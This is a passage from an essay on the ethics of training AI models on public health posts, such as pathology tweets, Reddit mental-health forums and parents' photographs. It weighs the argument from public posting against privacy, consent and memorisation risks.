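The team used these to fine-tune CLIP, a general model that learns to match pictures with captions. Given a slide and several possible diagnoses, the resulting model, PLIP, can pick the one that fits best. On four outside collections, PLIP's F1 scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.83, compared with 0.03 to 0.48 for the original CLIP. Hospitals hold far more slides than Twitter does, but few come with a short expert description that anyone can download.

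The team left out tweets that Twitter had marked as possibly sensitive and released the other tweets' identification numbers instead of the pictures. If a doctor deletes a tweet, people who download the list later can't retrieve it. PLIP can't generate images or text, so it can't reproduce a slide or caption as an image generator or chatbot might.

A tissue slide reveals little about the patient's identity, but the post it appears in may reveal more. The doctor's account often names a hospital, the post's date suggests when the patient was treated, and the caption may give an age, a sex and a rare disease. In 2016 the pathologists Genevieve Crane and Jerad Gardner recommended that colleagues who post slides leave out identifying details, but the OpenPath team had no way to know which posts followed this advice.

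### Posts about mental illness

Reddit, a site of discussion forums, has been a main source for research on mental health because its users write at length under invented names. In 2017 Andrew Yates and colleagues collected posts by 9,210 users who had made statements such as "I was diagnosed with depression", along with posts by a much larger comparison group. In 2021 Shaoxiong Ji and colleagues trained a model called MentalBERT on 13.7 million sentences from forums including r/depression and r/SuicideWatch.

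Yates and colleagues shared their data only with researchers who signed an agreement protecting the users, and Ji and colleagues did not collect users' profiles. MentalBERT is built on BERT, which generates text poorly and revealed little about individual patients in the tests on hospital notes.

A pseudonym gives limited protection because anyone can search for a sentence from a public post. In a 2018 review of medical research papers about Twitter, John Ayers and colleagues found that 72% quoted at least one tweet. When they searched for the quoted words, they found the person who wrote them 84% of the time. A language model that repeats a sentence from Reddit's r/depression exposes its author in the same way, even if the developer deleted every username before training.

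Reddit began selling access to its users' posts in 2024, first to Google, for a reported $60 million a year, and then to OpenAI. The users receive none of the money.

### The argument from public posting

The case for training on public posts without asking has four premises:

1. Anyone could see the post.
2. The author chose to publish it.
3. Nobody deceived the author.
4. The benefit is large.

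A woman asks an online HIV support group whether her medication could be causing her insomnia. A pathologist posts a slide of a patient's rare tumour, with the patient's age and history. A father posts a photograph of his daughter's rash to ask other parents what it might be.

#### Anyone could see it

The pathologist's tweet passes easily, because the hashtag was meant to reach strangers. Anna's question passes only if the group is open. In 2010 the research company Nielsen copied posts from the mood-disorders forum of PatientsLikeMe, which only members could read. Joining is easy, but the writers had reason to think they were talking to other patients.

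Defenders can reply that a medical student could learn from all three posts without asking anyone, so a model should be free to do the same. This is a good reply as long as the model learns from the posts without repeating them. But some models can repeat Anna's question word for word to anyone who asks, which would be wrong for a student to do. The danger is greatest if a developer trains repeatedly on a small set of posts from HIV forums.

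Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity gives another reason to doubt the premise. The father shared the photograph with parents who might recognise the rash, and their access to it doesn't settle whether an image generator's developer may use it.

#### The author chose to publish it

Only Anna wrote about herself. The tumour was the pathologist's patient's, and the rash was the daughter's. In Lapine's case, nobody with the right to decide had chosen to publish anything.

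European law makes the same distinction. The GDPR lets organisations use health data that a person has "manifestly made public", and in its 2023 ruling on Meta, the Court of Justice held that the user must have clearly chosen to let an unlimited number of people see it. Anna's post in an open forum might qualify, but a post in a closed group would not. Neither would the slide, because the patient did not make it public.

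Parents decide for young children, including whether they take part in medical research, but the father was choosing only whether to ask for advice. His daughter may feel differently at 15 about a photograph that shows her face. In 2024 Human Rights Watch found photographs of 170 Brazilian children in LAION's dataset after checking a tiny fraction of it. Some came from family blogs and from videos that few people had watched. LAION confirmed the finding and promised to remove the links.

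#### Nobody deceived the author

Flo's users could complain that the company had lied to them, but Anna, the pathologist and the father can't, because public forums don't promise secrecy and many warn users that posts are public.

Avoiding deception is a low standard, though. Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes surveyed 268 Twitter users in 2018 and found that few had known that researchers could use their tweets. Most thought researchers shouldn't do so without asking. This shows that many users had not knowingly accepted the use of their posts, although the survey was small and concerned tweets in general, and people often object in surveys to practices they tolerate once someone explains the purpose. Whether the patient with the tumour knowingly accepted such use depends on what the doctor said. Agreeing to the use of a slide for teaching is fairly close to agreeing to its use in OpenPath.

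#### The benefit is large

This premise is strongest for the slide, because PLIP performed much better than the general model and a vague caption poses little risk to the patient. It is weaker for the rash, because Google's skin collection shows that developers can ask people for such photographs. However, that collection accepted only adults, so it can't replace pictures of children's rashes.

The benefit of applying a model to posts about mental illness depends on how people use it. In 2014 the British charity Samaritans released Radar, an app that scanned the tweets of people its user followed and alerted the user when one of them seemed suicidal. The people being scanned were not told. Samaritans pointed out that the tweets were public, but critics replied that a bully or a violent former partner could use the alerts to find someone when they were most vulnerable. The alerts could cause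 this harm even if the model leaked no data, because they revealed a person's vulnerability to someone who might not have noticed it. The charity withdrew the app within two weeks.

Together, the premises make a fairly good case for training on a slide with a sparse caption, even though the patient had no say, because it reveals so little about them. The case for training on the child's photograph is weak. The case for Anna's question is somewhere in between, and depends on whether the group was open and whether the finished model can repeat what she wrote.

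#### How researchers reply

Researchers who use health forums argue that they can't ask for consent on this scale. Nobody could contact the people who wrote 13.7 million sentences, many of whom have abandoned their accounts, and a message from a stranger about an old post on suicide could cause distress. The researchers also argue that forums reach people who never see a doctor, so hospital records can't replace forum posts. American research rules generally exempt studies of public information from full ethics review.

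Some of these researchers have set stricter rules for themselves. Adrian Benton, Glen Coppersmith and Mark Dredze, who had studied mental health on social media, published guidelines in 2017. They advised researchers to get consent where they can, avoid linking a person's accounts on different sites, take care when quoting posts, and restrict who receives the data.

These rules protect people well against other researchers, but some stop protecting them once a developer releases a model, because the model's users sign no agreement.

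Smaller studies can ask people for consent to use their data. In 2018 Johannes Eichstaedt and colleagues published a study of 683 emergency department patients who had agreed to share their Facebook posts and medical records. Software trained on the posts detected depression with an AUROC of 0.69, using only what patients had written before the diagnosis first appeared in their records. Consent also improved the data, because the team could check diagnoses against the records instead of trusting statements on a forum. But the people who agreed may differ from those who refused, and 683 is far too few to train a language model from scratch.

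For large collections, releasing links or identification numbers instead of the posts themselves is probably the most useful safeguard, because it lets authors remove their posts from later copies without having to know that the collection exists. It doesn't affect existing copies or already trained models.
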